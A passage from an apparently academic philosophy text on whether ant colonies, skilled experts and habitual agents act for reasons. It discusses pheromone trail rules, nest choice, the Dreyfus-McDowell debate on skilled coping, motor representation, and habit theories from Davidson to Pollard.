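The rule for the double bridge describes the traffic of a whole colony, and it is easy to assume that each ant also follows it. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, tested this by filming ants as they explored an empty arena. They estimated the pheromone at each point from how many ants had passed over it, and analysed about 600,000 movements to see how ants responded. The ants turned towards the side with more pheromone by an angle α:

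α = A (L − R) / (L + R)

L and R are the amounts of pheromone just ahead on the left and right, and A is now a constant of about 35 degrees. An ant with 30 units on its left and 10 on its right turns left by about 17 degrees on average, and just as far if the amounts are 300 and 100. This is an example of Weber's law, where a response depends on the difference between two stimuli relative to their total. The ants showed no sign of averaging over time what they had smelled.

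This response is proportional, like the bridge rule with n equal to 1. Perna and colleagues showed how a proportional response can make a colony settle on one branch, which earlier researchers had thought impossible. An ant approaching the fork turns slightly towards the stronger side at each step, but it also wobbles at random. Over many steps, the slight turns add up while the wobbles partly cancel out. Suppose the slight turn at each step is a tenth as large as the typical wobble. The ant then has about a 54% chance of being on the stronger side after one step, and about an 84% chance after 100 steps. In a simulation of such ants, about 70% of the traffic ended up on one branch.

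The simulation shows that a formula can describe a colony well without describing anything that goes on in an ant. The fitted value of n was also about 2 on the bridge but 4 when ants moved along a corridor, which would be strange if n measured a fixed feature of how ants respond. The simulation does not prove that a real colony works as the simulated one does, since Perna and colleagues measured ants in the open and walls affect how ants move on a bridge.

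Experiments with robots support a similar point about forks in a trail. An ant's choice of branch often depends on the angles at which the branches meet, as if the ant were assessing the geometry. In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, researchers programmed robots only to wander and to avoid walls and other robots. The robots could not detect forks, but they behaved at them much as Argentine ants do.

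### How a colony chooses a nest

Choosing a nest looks more like a decision than settling on a trail does, because the options differ in several ways and the whole colony has to end up in one place. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies in cavities such as rock crevices and hollow acorns. When something destroys their nest, scouts look for another. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and slowly leads a nestmate to it, a behaviour called tandem running. Scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor site than to a good one, so visitors accumulate faster at good sites.

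In 2002 Stephen Pratt and his colleagues described how a scout that meets enough nestmates at the new site stops leading others there one by one and starts carrying them, which is about three times as fast. The number of ants needed to trigger this switch is called a quorum. Suppose every ant at a good site brings one more every five minutes, while every ant at a poor site brings one more every ten. If each site starts with one scout, after half an hour the good site will have 64 ants and the poor site 8. With a quorum of 20, carrying would by then have started only at the good site. Many of these ants will have seen just one of the two sites.

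Nigel Franks and his colleagues found that colonies use a lower quorum in harsh conditions, which gets them under cover sooner but makes them more likely to choose a worse nest. A person in a hurry makes the same trade-off when she takes the first acceptable hotel.

Takao Sasaki and Pratt reported in 2011 that colonies can choose more consistently than single ants. They offered *Temnothorax* ants, which like dark nests with small entrances, a choice between one nest with a darker interior and another with a smaller entrance. In some trials they added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. People shopping for cameras or flats often shift towards the option that beats such a decoy, although the decoy gives them no reason to. The decoy had a similar effect on ants choosing alone, but not on whole colonies.

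Decision theorists usually require a rational agent's preference between two options to stay the same when someone adds an irrelevant third option, or decoy. Colonies came closer to meeting this requirement than individual ants did, so someone who takes the intentional stance towards an ant has at least as good a reason to take it towards a colony. But according to Sasaki and Pratt, the decoy affects a colony less because most of its ants visit only one nest and few compare anything with the decoy, whereas a lone ant has to visit several nests and compare them. The colony's consistency is good evidence that we can describe it as having preferences, but no evidence that it represents the options and weighs them up.

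### The desert ant's record of distance

A single ant may represent more than its colony does. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food alone, following a winding path, and then run almost straight home. To do this, they need to track both direction and distance. Dhein lists three ways biologists have proposed that insects might measure distance: by how much energy they have used, by how fast objects have moved across their field of view, or by signals from their own walking movements.

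Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the third hypothesis in 2006. They let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and cut others' down to stumps before the ants set off home. The ants on stilts ran about 15 metres before they began searching for the nest, and those on stumps ran less than 6. These errors are roughly what we would expect if an ant takes as many strides home as it took on the way out. When ants later made the whole trip on their altered legs, they judged the distance well.

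Many people take this as evidence of an internal record that represents distance, because something in the ant builds up on the outward journey, guides the return to a nest it can't see, and can be wrong. But one can also describe the record as a quantity that increases as the ant walks away and decreases as it walks back, with the ant starting to search when the quantity reaches zero. On this reading, the quantity is a trace that the ant is built to react to, like the bacterium's chemical trace of recent sugar levels. The ant on stilts goes wrong because changing its legs made the mechanism that normally brings it home misfire, not because it has a false belief about where its nest is.

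Dhein's discussion offers some support for the second reading. When biologists say that an ant has "information" about distance, they seem to require a relationship that holds in many environments. All three hypotheses meet this requirement, because an insect uses energy and moves its legs wherever it walks, and most places contain stationary objects for it to see. Dhein suggests that one can state such requirements without words like "meaning" or "about". He acknowledges the familiar objection that accounts of this kind would also attribute intentionality to Watt's governor.

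The case for a representation is nevertheless stronger here than it was for the governor. The engine acts on the governor's arms the whole time, but the nest doesn't act on the ant while it runs home. If experimenters pick up a desert ant at the feeder and release it somewhere else, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder, and searches there. Something inside the ant guides it in place of the sight or smell of the nest. An enactivist can still deny that this has content, but can't easily deny that it stands in for something absent.

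The foragers' individual records don't give the colony a map. Each forager's record is of her own journey and doesn't depend on her nestmates having records. For the colony itself to know where the food is, beyond what its members each know, something would have to combine their information.

### Ismael's test

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, distinguishes systems by whether this happens. In a self-organising system, order emerges from parts that respond to their own immediate surroundings. For example, when food runs out, the separate cells of a slime mould release a chemical and move to where it is most concentrated, gathering into a single body without anything directing them. The chemical field contains information about where the cells are, and it affects every cell. But its effect on a cell is always the same, and nothing combines the information in the field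 with anything else.

Ismael's example of a self-governing system is a ship that navigates by a map. The crew take readings, and someone uses them to mark the ship's position. The officers compare this with the destination, choose a direction and give orders. The ship moves, the crew take new readings, and the cycle repeats. The map combines different sailors' observations with information already stored, and it describes the sea in a way that doesn't depend on where the ship is. She thinks that descriptions in terms of goals and reasoning literally apply to such a system, whereas for an ant colony they are only a useful summary of what it does.

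Ismael imagines a ship whose sailors and officers each do a small task without understanding the whole voyage, and she allows the map itself to be spread across a computer network. A colony could therefore have a plan that no ant knows of, just as a person has plans that no neuron knows of. Whether it does depends on whether the colony as a whole contains anything that works like the map.

Ismael describes several ways the difference shows in behaviour. A self-governing system can change how it responds as soon as its circumstances change, and it can carry out long, complicated plans. It can also be influenced at a single point. A government that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can give an order to head office, but an ant colony has no equivalent. The queen lays eggs and doesn't give orders, so moving a trail requires changing what many ants meet on the ground.

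By this test, the double bridge is a clear case of self-organisation. The Argentine ants stayed on the long branch because only pheromone could redirect them, and the short branch had very little. By contrast, a ship's officers who learned of a shorter channel could take it at once, even after years of using the old one. Ismael points out that an observer can still learn from the ants' trail, since she could follow it to spilled sugar and decide where to clean, but in her view the ants heading there have no information about where the sugar is.

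She is less convincing when she says that colonies behave in more or less the same way under the same conditions, whereas people are hard to predict because so much depends on what they believe and want. Different groups of ants chose different branches of the same bridge. Their choice was unpredictable because of chance, so unpredictability is not evidence of self-governance. A change in behaviour that suits the new situation is better evidence.

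Nest choice is a harder case. In 2007 Franks and his colleagues let *Temnothorax* colonies explore a mediocre nest for a week while their own nest was still intact. They then destroyed the old nest and offered each colony a choice between the familiar nest and an identical new one. The colonies preferred the new one, as if they remembered having rejected the other. The ants had no use for the information when they acquired it, but it later changed what the colony did. In this respect it resembles the stored information in Ismael's map.

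However, the preference disappeared when the experimenters removed possible pheromone marks or turned the landmarks around just before the move. This suggests that the colony's "memory" consisted of scents near the nest and what individual scouts had learned about the place. Each scout could respond to these when she arrived, without the information being combined anywhere. The lower quorum in harsh conditions has a similar explanation, since each ant can feel the conditions herself.

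Someone could object that this makes the test too easy to fail. The colony's response is fixed if we count a destroyed home and a familiar smell together as one complicated stimulus, but we could also describe a person as giving fixed responses to very complicated stimuli. Ismael admits that she has no neutral way to say what counts as one stimulus. Behaviour alone will therefore not always settle whether a system is self-governing, so we also have to look at how information travels through it. In *Temnothorax*, the nearest thing to a map is the number of ants at each site, which pools many scouts' judgements. But this number only measures how well recruitment to a site is going, and a scout that finds a quorum there simply starts carrying nestmates.

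### Is there something in between?

On Ismael's account, self-organisation covers everything from lasers to ant colonies, so it may miss something that colonies have and lasers lack. Sarosiek (2025), in *From simple rules to quasi intentionality*, proposes a middle category. A system is quasi-intentional if it anticipates disturbances, improves its response over time and retains what worked, even though none of its parts represents the goal. Her example is the ant *Camponotus barbaricus*, whose workers start building barriers out of pine needles before any threat appears. When someone removes part of a barrier, the colony often rebuilds the previously stable sections first, even if different workers are involved.

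Sarosiek simulated this with ten ants on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each ant perceives only what is within three cells. An ant carrying a needle has a 10% chance of dropping it where no other needles are nearby, rising to 50% where needles are densest. Spots where needles stay put become more attractive to builders. Every 500 time steps, a disturbance halves the structure everywhere. Over 300 runs, the average stability of the barriers was about nine times higher in late cycles than in early ones. The layout after a disturbance overlapped with the earlier layout by 80% on average.

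The simulated ants did much less to anticipate the disturbances. Building activity before a disturbance fell short of the threshold Sarosiek had set for a clear effect, and she interprets it as a weak forward bias, not as prediction. Even that interpretation may be too strong, because the ants have no information about when the next disturbance is due and would build in the same way if it never came. Showing anticipation would require evidence that building increases as a regular disturbance approaches, and that the increase shifts when the schedule changes.

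The other two results are also weaker than they look. The model measures stability by how long needles have stayed in place, so the score can rise just as time passes. And a disturbance that halves the structure everywhere may leave much of the layout where it was, in which case a large overlap doesn't show that the ants rebuilt anything. Sarosiek has not yet fitted the model to measurements of real colonies. She suggests removing the attractiveness of stable spots from the simulation, which would at least show whether the effects depend on the traces.

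The category could still be useful for real ants. A colony that rebuilds the sections that held last time responds to its own history, unlike a thermostat, which returns a room to a set temperature. Sarosiek leaves open whether this needs a new name or is just a richer kind of self-organisation. In her simulation, the programmer decided what counts as stable. The case is stronger that a real colony has norms of its own, because its members feed the brood that will replace them and maintain the nest they all depend on, much as a cell rebuilds its own parts. If enactivists are right about minimal agency, this self-maintenance is a more promising basis for colony-level goals than anticipation is.

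### Beliefs and goals at the level of the colony

The most generous answer is that colonies have beliefs and goals in the same sense that people do. Dennett's intentional stance supports this view, since he applies the stance to termite colonies as well as people and, as Ismael notes, sees no point at which "as if" beliefs become literal ones.

Biologists often talk this way when they describe animals or genes as having strategies. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines the habit as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called it a trap when applied to evolution, because it is useful in some contexts but tends to mislead people about fundamentals. Dennett replied that he had looked in Godfrey-Smith's book for examples of biologists being led astray and found none. Veit sides with Godfrey-Smith and tries to supply examples.

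In the double bridge experiment, someone who assumes that the colony wants the shortest route to food will correctly predict what happens when both branches are there from the start, but will wrongly predict that the colony switches when the short branch is added later. Dennett could reply that the colony believes the long branch is still the best way. But our only reason to ascribe this belief would be that the ants stayed on the long branch, which the pheromone rule already predicts. Bennett's objection to crediting a thermostat with beliefs therefore applies here too.

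A realist about beliefs would want to see a colony combine facts that different ants had learned separately. Suppose some ants discover that a new bridge leads from the nest to a platform, and others, arriving at the platform from elsewhere, discover that it connects to food. No ant has made the whole journey. The experimenters then replace the surfaces so that no trail remains. If large numbers of foragers immediately set off across the new bridge for the food, something in the colony must have combined the two discoveries, which would be good evidence for a colony-level belief. If they go only after a few ants have found the whole route by chance and marked it, local rules are enough to explain their behaviour. Honeybees come closer to pooling facts of this kind than trail-laying ants do, because a returning forager's dance indicates the direction and distance of food to bees that have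 never been there, but each bee that follows a dance still acts on it individually.

On present evidence, ant colonies have goals only in the sense that does not require representing them. They repair nests, replace workers and find new homes by different routes when something blocks the usual one. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl cannot change its route in this way. Wallis is therefore right that a colony can defend itself without representing an enemy, but wrong to infer that it has no goals. On a realist version of the causal theory, the colony does not defend itself intentionally, because no belief or desire of the colony's causes the defence.

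Most of the Sagrada Família was unbuilt when Antoni Gaudí died in 1926, but he left plaster models of the rest. In 1936, early in the Spanish Civil War, rioters smashed them. Architects later pieced the fragments together, worked out the geometry and continued building from it. Termites can repair a damaged mound by responding to what is left of it, but the architects were repairing a representation of parts of the church that did not yet exist, so that other people could build them.

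## Is skilled action without deliberation done for reasons?

A mason who has cut stone for thirty years may strike most of his blows without thinking about them. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this fluent activity skilled coping. He held that it is the normal form of human action and that people deliberate only when it breaks down. He drew on two phenomenologists, philosophers who begin by describing experience closely. Martin Heidegger observed that someone absorbed in hammering does not notice the hammer until something goes wrong. Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people understand their surroundings first of all through what their bodies can do in them. If Dreyfus is right, the causal theory of action applies to beginners and people in difficulty, but not to experts whose work is going well.

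### A tension in place of a goal

In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus describes five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear at ten miles an hour because her instructor gave her that rule. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver leaving a motorway uses her speed and the road surface to work out whether she is going too fast, then decides what to do. A proficient driver sees at once that she is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down by the right amount without comparing alternatives. Dreyfus thinks that practice has replaced the expert's rules with an ability to distinguish thousands of kinds of situation, each of which prompts its own response.

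On this account, skilled action is guided by a felt tension rather than, as others hold, by a represented goal. A visitor to a gallery moves to the distance from which she can see both the whole painting and its details, without working out what that distance is. A good tennis player feels her arm going up and the racket turning as the ball and her opponent require. She senses whether she is getting closer to the right position and moves to reduce the tension. Dreyfus thinks she could not represent the final position of her racket even if she tried, because she doesn't know what she does when she returns a ball.

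Dreyfus saw a difficulty here and addressed it in *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2002 paper that shares its title with Brooks's. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher can find a hidden object without knowing where it is, but only because another player knows. Similarly, the tennis player's sense that she is getting closer to the right stroke seems to require something in her that already specifies what the right stroke is.

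He replied with a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described brain activity as moving over an energy landscape whose hills and valleys depend on past successes and failures. The activity tends to move downhill, like a ball. In the simplest version, with x as the current state and E as its height:

dx/dt = −dE/dx

Suppose a system moves down the landscape E = (x − 3)² at a rate of −dE/dx. Its rate is −4 at x = 5 and −2 at x = 4, so it slows down as it approaches 3 and settles there. It responds only to the slope at its current position, without comparing that position with a stored copy of the number 3. Dreyfus concluded that a player's movements can approach an optimum that neither she nor her brain represents, except in the very weak sense that the landscape reflects her past experience.

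This is a good answer to the puzzle about "hot" and "cold". The best racket position could be an unrepresented goal, like the speed at which Watt's governor keeps an engine. But the landscape has to be different for every shot, so something in the player must register where the ball is heading before it arrives. Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, argues that Dreyfus's considerations show only that action needs no conceptual representation. In one of Dreyfus's examples, people in a lift shuffle until they are a comfortable distance apart, without thinking about that distance or being able to say what it is. They may still be in some state that represents how far away the others are.

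### Schneider and motor intentionality

Merleau-Ponty's best-known evidence for a bodily kind of understanding came from Kurt Goldstein and Adhémar Gelb's studies of Schneider, a soldier who suffered a brain injury in the First World War. When a mosquito bit him, Schneider's hand went straight to the place, but he could not point to a place on his body when a doctor asked him to. Merleau-Ponty concluded that Schneider was aware of the bite as somewhere to scratch, but not as a location he could pick out for any other purpose. He called the body's directedness at a task "motor intentionality". It consists in being able to deal with something rather than having a thought about it.

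Healthy people show a milder version of the same split. Merleau-Ponty wrote that a typist has "knowledge in the hands" of where the letters are. In 2014 Kristy Snyder, Gordon Logan and their colleagues asked skilled typists to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. On average the typists typed over 70 words a minute but placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly.

The neurologist Georg Goldenberg has questioned whether all of Schneider's symptoms were genuine, but later patients support the main point. A woman known as D.F. could not say how a slot was tilted or show its angle with her hand, yet she turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through. Her injury had damaged the visual pathway that serves recognition but largely spared the one that guides reaching.

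These cases are strong evidence that people can act on a location or an angle without being able to think about it, but weaker evidence against representation. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, propose that Schneider had lost some explicit representations, which involve attention and can be used in reasoning, but kept a simpler kind, which combines information from the senses and guides movement. Their standard for this simpler kind is low, since a toy vehicle with two sensors and one motor meets it if its sensors reliably track another vehicle. An enactivist can therefore accept that Schneider's brain contained such states but deny that they are representations, as van Gelder did with the governor's arms.

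### McDowell on knowing why

The philosopher John McDowell holds that an adult draws on her concepts even when she is completely absorbed. He means that what she perceives and does has a form that she could take up in a judgement, even if she isn't describing her actions to herself. For example, if she sees a shade of colour that she can't name, she can still remember it and reason about it. McDowell therefore expects an absorbed chess master to be able to explain his move.

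Dreyfus denied that skilled action without deliberation is done for reasons, because he thought full absorption leaves nothing to give reasons about. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a book on the debate, compares his view with Jean-Paul Sartre's description of someone running after a streetcar. Sartre's runner has lost all thought of himself but is still aware of the streetcar as something to overtake, while Dreyfus's expert is aware only of attractive and repulsive forces. Since Sartre's runner could easily say why he is running, Dreyfus needed his more extreme description to be true of most skilled action, but it seems to fit few activities.

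Dreyfus and McDowell both discussed Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base. Dreyfus blamed this on thinking. In *The return of the myth of the mental*, he argued that people who monitor what they are doing perform at best competently, and that McDowell cannot explain why, because McDowell thinks concepts are at work whether or not people monitor themselves. McDowell replied that even when Knoblauch was playing well and not attending to his throws, he knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. Dreyfus also thought it was a category mistake to say that unexercised concepts are at work in everything a person does, because we exercise capacities on particular occasions and they cannot "pervade" the rest of our activity. This is a fair complaint about the word "pervade", but it does not affect McDowell's point about Knoblauch,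 who would have thrown to a different base if the runner had been heading there.

The review calls "to get him out" a banal fact because it does not explain why a player moves exactly as he does at a particular moment. Players who give more detailed explanations may be wrong. Many cricketers have been convinced that they keep their eyes on the ball throughout its flight, but experiments show that they don't. Air Force psychologists similarly found that flight instructors did not scan their instruments in the order they taught.

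These mistakes matter less here than they seem to. Knoblauch's throws were intentional under the description "throwing to first base", and he had a reason for doing that. He may have had no reason to release the ball at one angle rather than a slightly different one, and he need not have released it at that exact angle intentionally.

The basketball player Larry Bird is a harder case. Dreyfus liked to quote Bird's remark that he had often passed the ball and "not realized I've passed it until a moment or so later". If Bird meant this literally, Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply to the passes, because he did not know he was making them. He was still playing basketball on purpose, and presumably trying to help his team score.

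### Searle's intention in action

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, defended a version of the causal theory. He held that whenever people act intentionally, an "intention in action" represents what they are trying to do and causes their bodies to move. He argued that the intention is distinct from the movement because either can occur alone. Someone with closed eyes and a numb arm may think he has raised it when another person is holding it down. A surgeon can make a patient's arm move by stimulating the patient's brain, but the patient will not feel that he moved it.

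Searle thought that intentions work only against a background of abilities that are not themselves representations, and he didn't think each small movement needs its own intention. A beginner at tennis may have to intend to bend her knees, whereas a better player intends only to return the serve. Because of her training, the better player bends her knees without a separate intention to do so, but she still bends them intentionally, as part of returning the serve.

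Dreyfus objected that skilled action doesn't feel like this, since the player feels the situation drawing the stroke out of her. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, cite a comparison by the philosopher Sean Kelly. A child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. On Kelly's view, we make the same mistake when we attend to our typing, find an intention to type an "f", and conclude that it was there all along. But the child can't see the light when the door is shut, so he has no evidence that it is off, either. How an action feels is poor evidence about what caused it, and this is a bigger problem for Dreyfus than for Searle because Dreyfus relies more on how action feels.

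Dreyfus distinguishes coping from merely being moved. He says a person in flow experiences her movements as actions if she could stop them at will and the situation draws them out of her. Davidson's climber fails this test because he could not stop his hands from loosening. A contagious yawn seems to pass it. Seeing someone else yawn draws it out of us, it relieves a tension and we can usually stifle it, but we don't normally yawn on purpose. Searle can exclude the yawn because the yawner had no intention to yawn, but Dreyfus would need to add something about what skilled movements are for.

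Gehrman and Schwenkler describe two drives to work and count only the first as expert intentional action. On Monday the driver is relaxed and attends to the road. On Tuesday she argues with her spouse by voice message, grinds the gears and arrives at the office when she should have gone somewhere else. The drives feel different, but the difference is in her attention and skill. She still put the car into second gear on purpose on Tuesday, even though she did it badly.

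### Motor representations and the stand-off

A pianist makes too many finger movements to form an intention about each one, and enactivists see this as a reason not to explain skill by representations. Schlosser sets out a common reply in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*. Many scientists explain movement by motor schemata, which are sets of commands that start and guide a movement and represent its goal. They are subpersonal, meaning they belong to the system controlling the movement and the person need not be aware of them. A beginner on the guitar has to think about where each finger goes. With practice she only has to intend to play the chord, and later only the tune. The system also compares predicted feedback, which Clark and Grush discuss, with the actual feedback and makes corrections.

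The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A violinist may decide in the morning to practise, intend at six o'clock to start now, and then have motor intentions that shape the strokes of her bow. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2020), in *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action*, argue that motor representations are about the outcomes of actions. They suggest that people use the same representations when they watch others act, which would explain why skilled performers learn more from watching.

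A study of monkeys offers some of the best evidence that the motor system registers outcomes as well as movements. In 2008 Maria Alessandra Umiltà and her colleagues trained monkeys to pick up food with two kinds of pliers. One kind gripped when the hand closed, and the other when it opened. Many neurons in the monkeys' motor areas fired at the same stage of the grasp with both tools, even though the fingers moved in opposite directions.

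Logan and Matthew Crump found evidence in 2010 that the human motor system also registers errors separately from the person. They secretly corrected some of typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into words typed correctly. The typists usually believed what they saw on the screen, accepting blame for the inserted mistakes and credit for the corrected words. But their fingers slowed down only after they had actually hit a wrong key.

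Motor representations would also help the causal theory with Davidson's climber, because no motor representation of letting go guided his hands. But it is not obvious how an intention triggers the right motor representation. Butterfill and Sinigaglia raised this problem, and they think that the two have different formats, somewhat as a written address differs from a route on a map. If so, a person's reasoning about what to do cannot extend directly to the motor representations that guide her movements.

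Schlosser concedes that this reply to the enactivists yields only a stand-off. It answers one of their main objections by showing that representations could explain skilled coping without attributing thousands of intentions to the person. But it does not show that representations are the only possible explanation. An enactivist can describe the monkeys' neurons and the typists' slowing fingers as parts of a system that settles into a grasp or reacts to a disturbance. As with the fielder's fingers, both sides can accept the results and still disagree about whether anything is being represented.

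Even if motor schemata represent outcomes, they aren't the agent's reasons. A schema may represent the keys under a pianist's hand, but she plays the piece because her daughter asked for it. To explain why she is playing at all, we need to mention something she knows or wants.

### Do experts stop thinking?

Dreyfus was right that some kinds of attention harm skilled performance. In 2002 Sian Beilock and her colleagues asked experienced golfers to monitor their swing as they putted and say "stop" when they finished it. The golfers putted less accurately than when they listened for a particular tone while putting. But the harmful task directed their attention to the mechanics of the swing, and a golfer can also think about the slope of the green or how much risk to take.

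Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that experts often do think in these ways. She describes dancers deciding how to respond to the music and whispering "stretch-lift-whoosh" to stay focused. In her view, automatic performances lack spark. She also points out that Knoblauch never said that thinking caused his trouble.

Fast skills can be just as sensitive to circumstances. Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011), in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, discuss a cricketer who has less than half a second to hit a ball arriving at 140 kilometres an hour. Yet his stroke reflects what he knows about the bowler, the state of the match and where the fielders are standing. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain later proposed that thought and automatic control usually work together, with thought handling strategy and automatic control handling most of the execution.

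Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, studied a learner mountain biker adapting to major changes in technique and equipment. The rider solved fairly complex problems while riding, and Christensen and Bicknell argue that the adjustments were too large for automatic processes to have made. Dreyfus could reply that he always expected learners to think, but that reply is less convincing for airline pilots. The most experienced pilots have been found to analyse situations more than others do, which helps them respond quickly to trouble. An expert who keeps looking for harder challenges will also spend much of her time in the difficult conditions where Dreyfus allowed for deliberation.

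This undermines the inference that skilled action is mindless because it is fast and fluent, though it doesn't show that experts think about everything they do.

### Does skill require knowing facts?

Intellectualists about skill, including Jason Stanley and Carlotta Pavese, go further than McDowell. They argue that people exercise skills in intentional actions, and that intentional action depends on propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case. They conclude that skill depends on propositional knowledge too. On this view, a swimmer must know that this is a way to stay afloat, even if she can express that knowledge only by saying "like this".

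The premise about intentional action is open to doubt. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on a pad because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not know whether he is succeeding, but if the tenth copy is legible, he made it intentionally. So a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. An intellectualist can reply that the man still knows that pressing hard is a way to make copies.

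Some philosophers who draw on Anscombe reject the premise. They explain intentional action by instructive representations, which let an agent respond to something on purpose, in a way that is supposed to suit it. These representations are appropriate or inappropriate, rather than true or false. A cat stalking a bird can represent the bird in this way without knowing any propositions. If someone gets up to make coffee and trips on the way to the kitchen, her response was still appropriate and only its execution went wrong.

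On this view, an action is intentional if it has the form of a solution to a problem the agent faces and she can adjust when she applies the wrong solution. Its defenders already define representation by what an agent is in a position to do intentionally, so they avoid defining intentional action by the representations that cause it. The view offers a plausible alternative to propositional knowledge, but it gives less support to Dreyfus's claim that skill needs no representation. His tennis player is ready to respond appropriately to the ball and would therefore count as representing it on their definition.

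### A master's move in blitz chess

Dreyfus relied heavily on fast chess, in which grandmasters can take five seconds or less over a move. He and his brother asked Julio Kaplan, a former junior champion, to play at this speed against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own, and Dreyfus concluded that Kaplan was playing strategically without any plan.

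But adding numbers may leave a player free to think about the board. Saariluoma and Kalakoski found that people play worse when they have to count the corners of a letter in their heads, a task that uses visual memory. A modest drop in Kaplan's play might also have gone unnoticed against a weaker opponent. When Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, which gave him less time for each move, his rating fell from about 2,750 to 2,646. Gobet and Simon called this drop slight, but under the standard rating formula a player rated 2,750 would score about 65% against one rated 2,646. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2018) used two small studies to argue that chess players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game.

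Suppose a chess master with thirty seconds left gives up a knight to expose her opponent's king. Dreyfus would say that she responded directly to the position, and that any plan she later describes is a reconstruction. McDowell would say that she moved the knight to expose the king and knew this at the time, whether or not she put it into words. For Searle, her intention to attack governed the move, and years of practice let her carry it out without calculating. Montero would add that she may have calculated the move.

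Motor representations explain how a chess player's hand gets the knight to the right square, but not why she chose that square. *Expertise and Intuition* discusses theories that players store patterns of pieces in memory and that a familiar pattern brings a good move to mind. An intellectualist would say she knew that sacrificing the knight was a way to attack. A defender of instructive representations would say that seeing the king's weakness enabled her to play a move that suited it.

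One way to choose between these views is to keep the position the same and change what she wants. If a draw would win her the tournament, she may keep the knight and play a safer move just as quickly. Dreyfus could count the tournament standings as part of the situation that prompts her move, even though they are not on the board. But the standings favour the safer move only if she cares more about winning the tournament than this game. If her choice changes with what she wants, she makes the move for a reason, even without time to think.

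## Are habitual actions intentional?

A chess player who needs only a draw may choose a safer move as quickly as she would otherwise have chosen an attack. Habits can be slower to adjust when what someone wants or knows changes. Suppose that Maria moved house at the weekend, after five years at her old address. On Tuesday she drives home from work thinking about a meeting, turns left at the traffic lights as usual, and parks outside the old house. She had not forgotten the move, since she would have given her new address if a colleague had asked for it as she left the office.

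Before the move, the same left turn did take her home. Most people would say that she made it on purpose, even on evenings when she gave it no thought. This judgement is the first of three claims that cannot all be true:

- Many habitual acts are intentional.
- An act is intentional only if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it.
- Beliefs, desires and intentions do not cause these habitual acts, because familiar circumstances set them off directly.

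Any two of these claims imply that the other is false, so every theory of habitual action has to give one of them up.

### Davidson's cook

Davidson would have denied that habit bypasses the agent's attitudes. A cook who spices his stew without thinking still has attitudes from which he could have reasoned to the same action. By the same standard, Maria turned left last month because she wanted to get home and believed that turning left would take her there.

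The cook's attitudes would justify what he does, but Davidson's theory also requires them to cause it. Larry's desire for cream soda justified his trip to the barber without causing it. If the cook left the spice out after learning that his guest was allergic to it, that would be some evidence of causation. Maria fails the corresponding test, because her beliefs about the way home changed at the weekend but she still made the same turn on Tuesday. Perhaps a belief caused the turn before she moved and only habit caused it afterwards, but nothing about how she drove suggests a difference.

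Di Nucci (2013) points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that, on Davidson's theory, someone intentionally flips a switch, under that description, only if she has a belief about flipping the switch. A belief about turning on the light is not enough. A drive home contains dozens of turns, signals and gear changes, and the theory requires a suitable belief for each one the driver makes intentionally. In other work, Di Nucci argues that automatic actions are counterexamples to the causal theory because they can be intentional even if no such attitudes cause them. A causal theorist can reply that the attitudes exist but are unconscious. Critics object that the only reason to believe in these attitudes is that the theory requires them.

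That complaint is too strong when applied to the beliefs themselves. Maria believed for five years that the left turn led home, and she would have said so if anyone had asked. A fairer complaint is that we have little independent evidence that this belief caused her to turn left.

Other causal theorists deny that automatic acts are intentional. Douskos (2017), in *Habit and Intention*, attributes this view to the philosopher Wayne Wu. Wu thinks a person acts intentionally under the descriptions that her intention controls, and he contrasts control with automaticity. On this view, before the move, Maria drove home intentionally but did not turn left intentionally. This is easy to accept for a single turn but harder for a whole morning routine, which nobody would describe as merely happening to a person.

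### Pollard and Di Nucci on control

Bill Pollard, who did much to revive philosophical interest in habit, explains habitual acts by the habit itself. We might say that a driver missed her turning because she carried straight on "out of habit". In *Explaining Actions With Habits*, Pollard (2006) takes this to refer to a pattern of behaviour that she regularly performs in certain circumstances and that repetition has made automatic. The explanation cites no belief or desire, and Pollard doesn't regard the habit as a hidden event that comes just before the act and causes it. In *Habitual Action, Automaticity, and Control*, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) describe his view as being that each act is part of the habit, and the habit is part of what makes the agent who she is. They note that this is more plausible for habits that matter to someone's sense of herself than for habits like putting on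 the left sock first.

A nervous tic can also be repeated and automatic, so Pollard needs a way to distinguish habitual actions from tics. In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) proposes that the agent must be able to notice good reasons to intervene and to act on them. A man who walks to work by the same route every day may take an umbrella or step round a crowd without abandoning the habit, and he can abandon it for the day if floods have closed his workplace. Because he can intervene in these ways, he controls his walk even on mornings when he has no reason to change anything.

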